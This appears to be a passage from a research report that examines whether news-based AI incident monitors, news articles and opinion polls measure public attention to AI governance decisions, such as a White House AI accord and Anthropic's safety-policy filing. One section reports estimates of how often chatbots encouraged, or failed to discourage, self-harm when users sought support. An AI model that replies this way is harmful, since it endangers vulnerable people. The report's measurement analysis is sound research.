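Several other recent studies examine how news outlets discuss AI. Lee and Park's *Framing Generative AI* (2026) found that *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* wrote mostly about the technology's effects on society and the economy. It also examined whom the newspapers held responsible for ethical problems. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) identifies six narratives in English and Spanish news, including surveillance and technology as business. *Post-GPT Policy*, by Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, compares how EU policy documents and media articles discussed risk around the time of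 ChatGPT's release and the AI Act's introduction. This comparison could help show whether journalists adopt regulators' language, but not how many reported on the law. The GDELT Project's *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* describes 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages from the two years after the chatbot's launch. Coverage surged while ChatGPT was new, then settled at a steadier level.

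Older studies are mainly useful as historical background. According to Piper and Pearman's review, research from before chatbots found that AI news dealt far more with productivity than with governance or ethics. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared the language in 5,846 articles from before and after ChatGPT's release. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) found a more reserved tone in reports on regulation and security.

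### The White House accord in the news

The two governance decisions below, both from the autumn of 2026, reached the public in very different ways. The president and the heads of AI companies announced the first, the White House accord of 29 September, in front of cameras. The articles are hand-picked examples, so they show what forms the coverage took but not how much there was.

Fox Business had a report online by 8 p.m. that evening. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) led with the order on what federal agencies should call AI and put the accord second. The next morning, Basu analysed the accord for the political news site Axios as part of a busy day for AI. Mascellino's article in the trade publication *Infosecurity Magazine* was mainly about the accord and summarised its provisions on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump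 unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), from the technology site TechSpot, covered the accord alongside the president's support for data centres and the new name for AI.

Outlets in Asia also covered the accord. The Pakistani daily The News International ran a bylined report, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). In India, Kanchwala wrote an explainer on who had signed, Open Magazine ran a staff report, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), and the web portal webindia123 published *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026). Three days after the signing, the Malaysian newspaper The Star covered the accord as a secondary item in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), a report on relations between the United States and China.

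The headlines differ in ways that would affect a search:

| Article | Word for the accord in the headline | "Super Intelligence" in the headline? |
|---|---|---|
| Compton | accord | Yes |
| Basu | "constitution" | No |
| Mascellino | accord | Yes |
| TechSpot | pact | Yes |
| The News International | accord | Yes |
| Kanchwala | accord | Yes |
| Open Magazine | accord | Yes |
| webindia123 | agreement | Yes |
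| The Star | none | No |

A headline search for "Super Intelligence" would find seven of these nine articles, including all five that a search for "accord" would find. Both searches would miss Basu's analysis, which is about the accord, and The Star's report, which is mostly about something else. A researcher might want to include Basu's analysis and exclude The Star's report, but would have to read both to know that.

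The articles also differed in how strong they made the commitments seem. webindia123's headline calls the agreement "morally binding", the president's description. Kanchwala's summary explains that it creates no legally binding rules, and Open Magazine's adds that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Each article would add one to a coverage count, but someone who saw only webindia123's headline might think the companies were legally obliged to keep their promises.

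Some of these outlets may have adapted agency copy, so the nine articles may not all be separate reporting. The trade press and the explainers gave the fullest descriptions of what the companies had agreed to, while the general political and business reports also gave space to the renaming of AI or other news.

### A threshold in a securities filing

Anthropic announced the second decision without a ceremony. On 10 November 2026, it stated in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

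The amount of coverage counted would depend heavily on which articles were included. Reporters covering a share sale usually write about its size and the company's revenue and likely value. Some may mention the threshold among other risks, and a few may make it their main subject. In an invented example, 900 articles cover the filing, 45 mention the threshold and nine are mainly about it. A report could present any of these numbers as "coverage of Anthropic's announcement", but only the last two concern the governance decision.

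A search for the company's name with "S-1" or "prospectus" would therefore return mostly financial news. It would also raise the baseline by matching some older articles, such as Basu's analysis of the White House accord, which mentioned Anthropic's leaked share prospectus six weeks before this statement. A search for "Responsible Scaling Policy", the policy's official name, would miss many reports for general readers. It would be better to collect everything outlets published about the company in the days after the filing and sort it by content.

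Financial newspapers are the most likely to read a filing closely, but many are behind paywalls. A licensed archive such as Factiva would therefore be a better choice than the method Allaham and colleagues used, which kept only articles that were free to download.

Researchers would also need a rule for counting inaccurate articles. Anthropic based its statement on what it expected, so an article that said its current models had already reached the threshold would have covered the decision but misreported it. Counting such articles separately would help show how many readers could have learned what the company said.

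### Which studies can detect a decision

The main studies differ in what they can show about a single law or policy:

| Study | How it chose articles | What it can show about one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez | By the law's name, in four newspapers | That these newspapers covered it, and how |
| Couaran and colleagues | By terms for generative AI and for governance | Whether AI policy news as a whole changed around that date |
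| Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues | By terms for generative AI in the title or opening | Whether it formed a main story cluster in a busy month |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | By AI terms, then by reported harm | Nothing directly |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | By AI terms, then by reported harm | Nothing directly |
| Piper and Pearman | By whether AI was a main topic | Nothing directly |

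Only the Spanish study selected articles because they were about a particular decision, so only it directly measures whether outlets covered one. It covers four newspapers in one country, and its main results are about themes and tone. Couaran and colleagues have a much larger corpus and a better design for detecting change, but they count articles about AI policy in general. Combining the two methods would come closer to measuring coverage of a decision than either does alone. Researchers would read articles to find those about the decision, whatever name the articles use for it, then count them in periods before and after it.

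## AI incident monitors built from news reports

Two public databases collect news reports of harm from AI as they appear. Volunteers and editors build the AI Incident Database (AIID), while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is mostly automated. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system led to harm, and an AI hazard as one in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm.

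People often quote totals from these databases as evidence that AI is doing more harm. Booth (2026), for example, reported in *TIME* that incidents in the AIID rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and that the 2025 total had passed 2024's by October. But the records come mainly from the news, so the totals also depend on what reporters cover. The monitors may therefore measure harm, attention to harm, or neither.

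### Volunteers and editors

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database (AIID) on the model of aviation safety databases, so that developers could learn from one another's failures. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how it works. A contributor submits a report through a public web form, an editor reviews it, and the database groups it with other reports of the same event. An incident is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The editors don't define harm strictly and accept a "plausible argument" that it occurred.

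In March 2025 the AIID held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. By mid-2026 it held 1,460 incidents, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Of the 5,866 submissions the database had received by then, 123 named contributors made 4,932. Most of these contributors seem to submit articles they happen to read, though some also run searches or set up alerts.

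The AIID groups reports by event, regardless of date, so a crash and the court case that follows years later should share an entry. *Whose Risks Count* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, follows the AIID's rule that a harmful event or continuous episode counts as one incident, together with any later investigations, lawsuits, fines and recalls.

The number of reports per incident, which ranges from 1 to 58, can understate media attention, which the database's founders hoped it would measure. Richards and colleagues found that a single prolific contributor often submits most of an incident's reports. One such contributor described stopping when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when time ran out, so the count can leave out the repetitive articles that make up much of heavy coverage.

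The contributors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. Seven incidents concern ShotSpotter, a system that police use to locate gunfire. Richards and colleagues suspect this may be partly because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports.

### How the OECD monitor works

The monitor has used its present method since November 2024. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

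1. From Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 articles a day, the monitor takes only story clusters tagged with an AI concept, such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars. There are about 1,000 of these a day.
2. Language models read Event Registry's summary of each cluster and label it an incident, a hazard or unrelated. A small model, GPT-4o mini, discards clusters that seem unrelated, and a larger one, GPT-4o, classifies the rest again.
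3. The models then classify each article in the cluster from its content, and the cluster takes the most common label. If two of its three articles describe a hazard, a cluster first labelled an incident becomes a hazard. If none describes either, the monitor drops the cluster.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and labels the country, type of harm, severity and people affected. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by how highly each outlet ranks in its country.
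5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new one belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new entry.

The second round of classification is useful because a short summary can misrepresent the articles behind it. But no later step can recover an event that Event Registry did not cluster or did not tag as AI. The OECD writes the summary and labels only once, when it creates the entry, so they may not reflect facts that emerge later.

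### Four days of articles

The software runs daily on events from one to four days earlier and adds articles to an entry for up to four days after Event Registry first registers the event. The OECD chose this window to capture the peak of coverage, and it warns that later articles are likely to be misclassified as a separate event.

This makes the monitor a poor source for measuring how long attention lasts. The average media storm that Litterer and colleagues identified went on for 15 days, so most of it would have fallen outside the window. Suppose a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, and outlets publish 60 articles in the first four days, 25 when the family sues three months later, and 15 when a regulator fines the company after a year. The AIID should show one incident with whichever of the 100 articles its volunteers submitted. The OECD monitor may show three entries, with 60,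 25 and 15 articles. Each would look like a brief story, although coverage of the case spanned a year.

The merging step may rejoin some of these pieces, but a summary of a lawsuit can read very differently from a summary of the original harm. Mengesha and colleagues think the window probably has a real effect on the monitor's totals, because articles about an incident often appear months or years later. *Whose Risks Count* used a much wider window. It compared records dated up to 45 days apart, and a language model then decided which ones described the same incident.

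The limit therefore makes stories seem shorter than they were and inflates the number of entries. To find out how long a story lasted, a researcher could use the monitor to identify it, then search a full-text archive for coverage from the following months.

### Ten entries a day, or thirty

The OECD gives the monitor's output as around 10 incidents or hazards a day in a summary table, but as 30 a day in the note beneath it.

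Growth figures for the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* differ, probably because they come from different periods. The monitor listed about 18,935 entries when its newest was dated 10 November 2026 and about 19,660 on 5 December, an increase of about 29 a day. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put the 2025 average at about 330 a month, or 11 a day. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reported that the monthly total had reached 435, or 14 a day, by the start of 2026.

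This explanation is only an inference. The OECD is also reclassifying its older entries, which could change the total without any new events. The discrepancy matters because 10 entries out of 1,000 AI news events would be 1%, while 30 would be 3%. Anyone quoting a share from the monitor needs to know which period it covers.

### What counts as an incident

The monitor's entries for 4 and 5 December 2026 include several that few people would call incidents. Some entries duplicate one another. "AI and Quantum Computing Fears Trigger Bitcoin Market Crash" and "AI-Driven Cryptography Fears Trigger Bitcoin Sell-Off" have the same date, and both describe Bitcoin falling below $50,000, apparently in the same sell-off.

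Other hazard entries record warnings, such as those in which Bill Gates, the investor Jaan Tallinn and the head of the British intelligence service MI6 each spoke about the dangers of AI. These entries show that outlets reported a speech, so counting them is a reasonable way to measure attention to AI risk but a strange way to measure danger.

The monitor also includes governance decisions. China's securities regulator issued rules against insider trading that explicitly cover algorithmic trading systems, and the monitor's language model labelled this an incident on the grounds that the trading had already harmed investors. Anyone using the monitor to check whether such rules reduced harm would be counting the rules themselves as harm. China's proposed rules on emotional attachment to robots share a hazard entry with a Samsung robot and a company developing robots for military use.

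The monitor is therefore a poor tool for checking whether a particular law or policy made the news. It includes a decision only if the software detects harm in the articles, and it may combine the decision with unrelated stories. The OECD's subtitle for the site, "automated media discourse monitor", describes these entries better than "incident" does.

### A rising count and a falling share

The OECD notes on the monitor's home page that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true if the amount of AI news grew faster than the number of incidents. For example, if incidents tripled while their share fell by a tenth, AI news must have grown about 3.3-fold.

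The count is good evidence that outlets reported more events that the OECD's software classified as AI incidents, and a newsroom or regulator might reasonably use it to plan its workload. The count does not show that AI systems became more dangerous, because people also used them far more and reporters may have become more willing to blame AI when something went wrong.

The falling share is evidence that harm did not take over AI news. It doesn't mean AI became safer, since more product launches or stock sales would lower the share even if the number of people harmed stayed the same. Both figures also count events, not the amount of coverage, so an event reported by 300 outlets counts the same as one reported by three.

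In November 2024, the OECD changed how it identifies incidents, which also makes recent years hard to compare with earlier ones. Until then, according to the OECD, it used a classifier trained on 1,762 examples. The classifier had 89% precision and 90% recall on a test set in which 245 of the 339 examples were real incidents. In the daily news, only about one AI event in 100 is a real incident, and precision falls when relevant items are rare. If, for illustration, the classifier wrongly accepted 5% of the other events, its precision would be about 15%. The actual rate is unknown because the OECD deliberately tested the classifier on difficult negative examples. Reclassifying the old entries with the new method should make the years comparable, but until that is finished, figures for earlier years will partly depend on the old classifier.

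The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and describes their shares of coverage as increasing, intermittent or declining. A theme's share can decline while the number of reports about it grows, so a campaigner and an opponent could disagree about whether press attention to an issue was rising or falling, and both could cite accurate figures.

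### Separating harm, use and reporting

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw incident count mixes three things: how often a system causes harm when people use it, how much they use it, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. The amount of use is the system's deployment exposure. In simplified form:

Recorded incidents = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

If a robotaxi company doubles its mileage and halves its crash rate per mile, its number of crashes stays the same. But if a notorious crash has made reporters three times as likely to cover later ones, a monitor built from news reports will record three times as many incidents, even though the cars are safer.

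Only the last term bears on attention, but researchers can isolate it only if they know the other two from another source. To estimate the other two, Mengesha and colleagues first write a precise question that defines who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. They then look for direct measurements, use indirect ones or expert estimates if they find none, and decline to answer if the plausible range is too wide.

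Their main example is how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm when US users sought support. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that rate to estimates of all US chatbot users. They then used OpenAI's evaluations to estimate that the share of undesired replies was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The table compares the results with the two news-based databases:

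| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6-fold |
| Separate cases among those entries | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
| Matching incidents in the AIID | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |
| Estimated conversations with harmful replies | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |
| Estimated share with harmful replies | 60% | 33% | Down 44% |

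The estimates suggest that the number of harmful replies rose by two-thirds while the risk in each conversation fell by nearly half. The number of OECD entries rose almost tenfold, but it does not measure the rate of harm. Most of the 77 entries were duplicates, reports of lawsuits, or general articles about how chatbots respond. They are weak evidence about the number of victims but reasonable evidence that the subject had become much bigger news.

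The estimates are rough because they assume that other chatbots behave like OpenAI's and they depend on OpenAI's own measurements. The direction of the result is also uncertain. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, their model gave a 58.6% probability that use was rising while harm per use fell, and a 9.8% probability that both were rising. The remaining 31.6% covered trends too unclear to classify.

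### California's collision reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check a news-based database against an official record. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AIID.

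The monthly correlation between the two series was only .123, which means one accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the AIID data by two months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation only to .199, which was not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", once using the AIID and once using the official record. The two agreed in 15.3% of months. Some agreement would happen by luck, so they calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

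κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance alone would have produced 9.7% agreement, so κ is (.153 − .097) / (1 − .097), or .062. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

This result is very poor, partly because the AIID had too few incidents to score well on this test. It had none in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase that the official record never entered. The two could therefore have agreed in at most 39 months, and κ could not have exceeded about .40.

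The paper has some inconsistencies too. It gives the period as 85 months, but its stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74. It also gives a range of 0 to 22 collisions a month but states that every month had at least one. The number of months doesn't change the main conclusion, because neither correlation reaches the significance threshold, which is about .21 for 85 months and .23 for 74.

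A more serious problem is that the two records differ in scope. The AIID's 75 self-driving incidents come from several jurisdictions and include allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driving software, which would never appear in a list of Californian collisions. This difference explains some of the mismatch, and the correlation might have been higher if Abraham and colleagues had compared only Californian crashes.

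The two records diverge most clearly for Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In the official record, Cruise's collisions dropped from between six and eight a month to almost none. The AIID's measure of self-driving risk rose in the six months after the suspension, though the rise was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues attribute it to a spike in media coverage of Cruise.

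The official mileage also allows a rough estimate of incidents per mile. Companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles from December 2020 to November 2024, and the AIID recorded 39 incidents in that time, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate seemed to fall over the period, but the trend was not statistically significant. The incidents came from more places than the miles did, so this rate is not a real crash rate.

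McGregor, who started the AIID, co-wrote the paper, so this was not a fully independent check of the database. But any bias would more likely have favoured the AIID, which makes the unflattering result more credible.

### Deepfakes and the Google Trends adjustment

Deepfakes have no equivalent of an official mileage record. For these, Abraham and colleagues tried to remove the effects of use and media attention statistically, using 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. To estimate exposure, they counted how many users had starred eight popular deepfake tools on the software site GitHub, giving older stars less weight. To estimate media attention, they used Google Trends, which measures how often people search for a term, in this case "deepfake". The model, slightly simplified, is:

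log(expected incidents) = baseline + trend over time + effect of searches + log(exposure)

A rise of one standard deviation in searches, about 24 points on Google's 100-point scale, was associated with 88% more incidents, but the association was not statistically significant (p = .121). Abraham and colleagues then used the difference, on a log scale, between the recorded and predicted numbers of incidents as a signal of risk. If the model predicted 5 incidents in a month and the database recorded 10, the signal before standardisation would be log 2, or 0.69.

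Adjusting for searches could remove evidence of real harm, because searches may rise when deepfakes do more harm. Searches also measure the public's curiosity, which may not match how likely a journalist is to report an incident or a volunteer to submit it. If a researcher wants to study attention itself, the adjustment would discard the data they need.

Abraham and colleagues used the signal to test 22 events, comparing the three months before each with the three months after. The table shows four of them, with changes in standard deviations and p-values adjusted for the number of tests:

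| Event | Change in signal | p |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook launches a deepfake detection contest, December 2019 | +1.77 | .006 |
| TikTok updates its policy, August 2020 | −1.78 | .002 |
| Governments sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023 | +0.44 | .288 |
| The EU's AI Act enters into force, August 2024 | +0.29 | .068 |

They conclude that platform rules can reduce deepfake risk, while broad frameworks such as the Bletchley Declaration and the AI Act had "null or perverse effects". The results for those two were null, and the statistically significant increases followed the Facebook contest and two earlier groups of policies.

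This is weak evidence about what either the declaration or the AI Act achieved. Each test compares three monthly values before the decision with three after it, so only a very large change would be statistically significant. Neither decision could be expected to cause such a change that quickly. The declaration placed no duties on people who make deepfakes, and the AI Act's transparency rules for AI-generated content did not apply until August 2026, nearly two years after the period tested. Other events in the same months could also have raised or lowered the signal.

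The TikTok result is no more reliable. The AIID recorded about 0.2 deepfake incidents a month before July 2020 and 0.3 a month from then until early 2022. It probably recorded one or two at most in the three months before and after TikTok's update, so the apparent success could depend on a single report.

The tests also can't show whether either decision drew attention to deepfakes. If the AI Act had led journalists to investigate more cases, searches would probably have risen too, and the model would have subtracted some of the increase.

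### A blog post becomes a study

Early in 2026 Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AIID, published a roundup of recent incidents on the database's blog. It described deepfake-enabled fraud as "now a default business model". Four days later *The Guardian* ran an article by Aisha Down headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

Abraham and colleagues use this episode to argue that the public wants authoritative statements about AI harm and that those who make them should be careful. The episode also matters for measuring coverage because the AIID collects news reports, the editor summarised them, and the summary became news. A count of articles on deepfake fraud that February would have included one based partly on earlier articles on the subject. If other outlets followed *The Guardian*, the increase would have been larger still, without any new fraud.

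The claim in the roundup may well be true. In its next roundup, the AI Incident Database (2026) reported that the pattern was still visible, but acknowledged that deepfake scams are prominent in reporting and that its intake reflects this. A newspaper would have given readers a better idea of how strong the evidence was by describing the earlier roundup as an editor's reading of news reports.

### Critics and defenders

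Richards and colleagues argue that the AI Incident Database can't be used to map AI harm because outlets prefer surprising or controversial cases, contributors submit only a small fraction of what outlets report, and nearly all of the reports are in English. The articles also rarely explain the technical cause of a failure, so developers can't learn from them the way airlines learn from crash investigations.

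Mengesha and colleagues accept most of this. They describe a series of filters that a harm must pass to enter a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it, and the report then has to be picked up for the database and judged relevant. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user passes these filters easily, but a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain neighbourhoods in a country where few people speak English probably doesn't.

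They still defend the use of news, mainly because the alternatives are worse. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but nobody has to publish the reports. California's law covers only the most advanced developers and catastrophic harms, and the reports are not made public. New York's similar law takes effect in 2027. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports. News therefore remains one of the best public sources across many kinds of harm. The OECD more modestly calls media reports a useful starting point.

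Mengesha and colleagues also argue that harm is so underreported that even a database with some duplicates gives a reasonable lower bound. Their argument is convincing for common harms that seldom make the news. Even with duplicates, the OECD monitor's 77 entries are far fewer than the estimated 4 million harmful chatbot replies in 2025. The argument is less convincing for rare harms that outlets nearly always cover, such as deaths caused by robotaxis, because duplicates could push the count above the true number.

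Richards and colleagues instead use the AIID to trace how people respond to AI incidents. Their best example is a 2023 case in which students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of female classmates. The reports describe parents writing to one another and organising meetings, the school promising to educate students, a police investigation, and calls for new laws. British outlets seem to have picked up the story only after the local council acknowledged it.

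This is closer to evidence of public debate than any article count, because the articles describe what parents and officials did. But it covers only a few heavily reported cases. Only 48 of the 962 incidents had reports that editors had tagged as responses, and most of those reports did not meet the database's definition of an official response from the developer or operator. Many recorded other people's reactions, which makes them less useful for holding companies to account but more useful for studying debate.

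### Testing for attention

The California comparison is strong evidence against using the AIID to measure crashes, but it doesn't show whether the database measures press attention well. Reporters ignore most minor collisions and write at length about a few serious ones, so even a perfect record of press attention might have correlated poorly with the official reports.

It may also fail at both. The AIID's intake depends on when its volunteers search and when they stop. The OECD's software applies the same rules every day, so it is the better candidate for measuring attention, but the four-day limit distorts how long stories last and how many there are. None of the studies here ran a proper test, which would take a sample of days, collect every article about AI harm from a fixed set of outlets, and check how closely each monitor's record followed the amount of coverage.

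Until someone does, the safest use of the OECD monitor is to merge duplicates by hand, then compare how many outlets covered each entry in its first four days. That would give a fair indication of which AI harms drew the most early press coverage. Researchers studying a law or a company's safety policy would still need to search for it separately, because neither monitor is designed to record decisions.

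## Surveys, searches and page views on AI policy

Unlike the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database, polls and records of what people look up online measure the public directly. American polls from 2025 and 2026 show that nearly everyone has heard of AI and that most people want the government to do more about it. But hardly anyone names AI as the country's biggest problem, and pollsters have rarely asked whether people know about a particular decision on AI.

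### What people name without a prompt

Gallup's monthly question is the best-known measure of unprompted concern. In the poll of 1–19 July 2026, it read "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). Gallup's *Most Important Problem* sorts the answers into categories, none of which is for AI. The closest is "Advancement of computers/technology", which less than 0.5% of people named each month from May to July 2026 and 1% named each month from August to October. In October, 26% named the government or poor leadership.

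One extra person in a sample of 1,000 could turn an asterisk into 1%. Three months in a row at 1% still suggest a real increase, but its size is unknown. Gallup may also undercount concern about AI, because it could count an answer such as "machines are taking people's jobs" under unemployment.

Other pollsters show people a list. In YouGov's *Most important issues facing the US*, a weekly tracker, registered voters answer "Which of these is the most important issue for you?" This question can only measure concern about AI if AI is on the list. YouGov changed the format in June 2025. Before then, people rated the importance of each issue and then chose among those they had rated equally. Now they choose from the full list, so a jump in any issue around that date may be due to the new format.

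Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm, ranked 39 issues by importance early in the year and put AI 29th. AI had also gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. Both results are useful for tracking AI policy, but quoting only the gain would leave out the 28 issues that still ranked higher.

### What people answer when asked about AI

The numbers are much higher when the question mentions AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an October poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked about specific worries between 1 and 5 October (*Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling*, 2026).

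| Poll, October 2026 | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Most important problem, no list | 1% named technology |
| AP-NORC | Speed of AI development | 64% said "too fast" |
| Navigator Research | Criminals and other bad actors using AI, for example in cyberattacks | 75% concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI and American workers | 84% of registered voters saw a threat |

People can give both kinds of answer without contradicting themselves. In Gallup's question, AI competes with inflation, war and everything else, while the other questions are only about AI. A question about AI also brings the subject to mind, and answering it takes little effort. Someone who hasn't thought about AI for months can answer from a general feeling, such as distrust of big companies. The answer may be sincere and show which side the person leans towards, but it doesn't show how often they think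 about AI.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports two surveys asking US adults whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. The first covered 1,330 people between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and 65% chose "too little". The second covered 1,320 people, most of them from the first survey, between 16 June and 19 July, and 68% chose "too little". Only 1% were unsure each time.

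In the first survey, 33% of the same people were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. That is a much better sign of how closely people follow AI policy than the 1%, because choosing between Washington and the states takes some idea of what the argument is about, and the question has no middle answer. On the earlier question, anyone uneasy about AI can say that the government has done too little, and anyone without a view can choose "about the right amount".

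In the summer survey, 47% of people who had not used AI in the past month had heard only a little about it or nothing at all. Yet 71% of these non-users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 2% were unsure.

Answers like these can also be unstable. Between the centre's two surveys, about four months apart, people's answers had a correlation of .64 on AI's expected effect on the country and .55 on whether they wanted new data centres nearby. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some people had presumably changed their minds, but others may have made up an answer on the spot both times.

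Support for a proposal can be very high before the public has had any chance to hear about it. *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a May poll of 1,000 people for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that studies marriage and family life. It found that 82% wanted the White House to vet AI models for safety, 4% were opposed and 14% were neutral. President Trump had not yet signed an order, so the poll is evidence of what people would like, but almost no evidence that they knew about the draft.

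Some pollsters brief people before questioning them. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland described the uses and promise of AI, then first asked how much people had read or heard about recent developments. Thirty percent said "a lot", 39% "some", 22% "a little" and 9% "nothing at all". CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the survey also found bipartisan majorities for five proposals to regulate AI. Briefing makes the answers more useful to a legislator who wants to know what voters would think if they looked into the matter, but a poor guide to what voters are thinking about now.

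### Polls that name a decision

Few polls ask whether people have heard of a particular decision. The best example is a Forsa survey of 1,001 people for Germany's TÜV Association, which represents technical inspection companies. According to The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act*, the question was "Have you ever heard of the European AI regulation (EU AI Act)?" The poll probably dates from late 2024, because BigData-Insider's *TÜV-Verband e.V* lists a 27 December 2024 item from the association about consumers' low trust in AI policy. By then the Act had been in force for about four months, after years of negotiation and reporting.

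The same poll found that 68% of people had little or no trust in government policies in Germany and Europe to limit the harms of AI. Since 72% had never heard of the Act, at least 40% of the sample (68 + 72 − 100) must have distrusted the policies without having heard of the main one. They may have had good general reasons to doubt politicians, but a researcher who saw only the 68% could easily mistake it for the public's opinion of the Act.

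Within a week of President Trump's AI summit on 29 September 2026 and his order that day renaming the technology "Super Intelligence", Navigator asked people about both events. In its poll, 59% had heard little or nothing about them. At most 41% had heard more than a little, compared with 83% who were hearing news about AI in general. Nearly all the coverage of the events was only a few days old when the interviews began, so people were about as likely to know about the order then as they ever would be.

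The figure is less informative about the White House accord itself. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes the order and the accord as a joint announcement, but Navigator's summary mentions only the summit and the order. Someone could have heard the joke about the new name on a late-night show without knowing anything about outside auditors. Navigator's poll also found that 83% of people were unfamiliar with Dario Amodei, co-founder of Anthropic, which signed the accord, and 65% were unfamiliar with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

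Other polls cover related topics but don't measure whether people have heard of a particular decision. In a survey of 1,000 registered voters on 9–10 March 2026, published by the Napolitan News Service (2026), 15% said they were following news about the US government's use of AI programs very closely and 38% somewhat closely. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, and the question named no decision. Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, had 1,421 people judge the risks of 48 AI systems and how to regulate them. Participants wanted some regulation of all 48, while the Act puts most of its duties on a few kinds of system. The study tests whether the public agrees with the law's approach, and people can agree or disagree with that approach without knowing that the law exists.

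No published poll seems to have asked by name about a state AI law, the accord or a company's safety policy, so nobody can say whether 240 articles about such a policy typically inform 20% of adults or 0.2%. The German result suggests that most people can remain unaware of a major law even after years of coverage, but it comes from one poll in one country, and the poll was not repeated alongside a count of articles.

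Repeating a survey question can show whether awareness is growing. Irish Examiner's *Most financial compliance professionals still unaware of EU rules governing AI* (2025) reported that 23% of compliance professionals, who need to know the law for their work, were familiar with the EU's AI legislation, up from 7% in 2024. Trade coverage, training courses and approaching fines could all have contributed to the increase.

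The wording of an awareness question can also affect the answers. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, published a survey of 25,024 people from June and July 2025 that asked about a different EU law, the Digital Services Act. Interviewers first gave the date the law came into force and described its aims, then asked, "Have you heard of this regulation?" The description helps people who know the law but not its name. It may also lead people to say yes just because the law sounds familiar.

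Researchers can estimate how often people falsely claim to have heard of a law by also asking about one that doesn't exist. Suppose 28% say they have heard of the real law and 12% say they have heard of the invented one. If 12% of the people who don't know the real law also falsely claim to, true awareness is (.28 − .12) / (1 − .12), or about 18%. The invented law is a negative control, which checks whether the method finds awareness where there can be none.

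### The AI Act and ChatGPT

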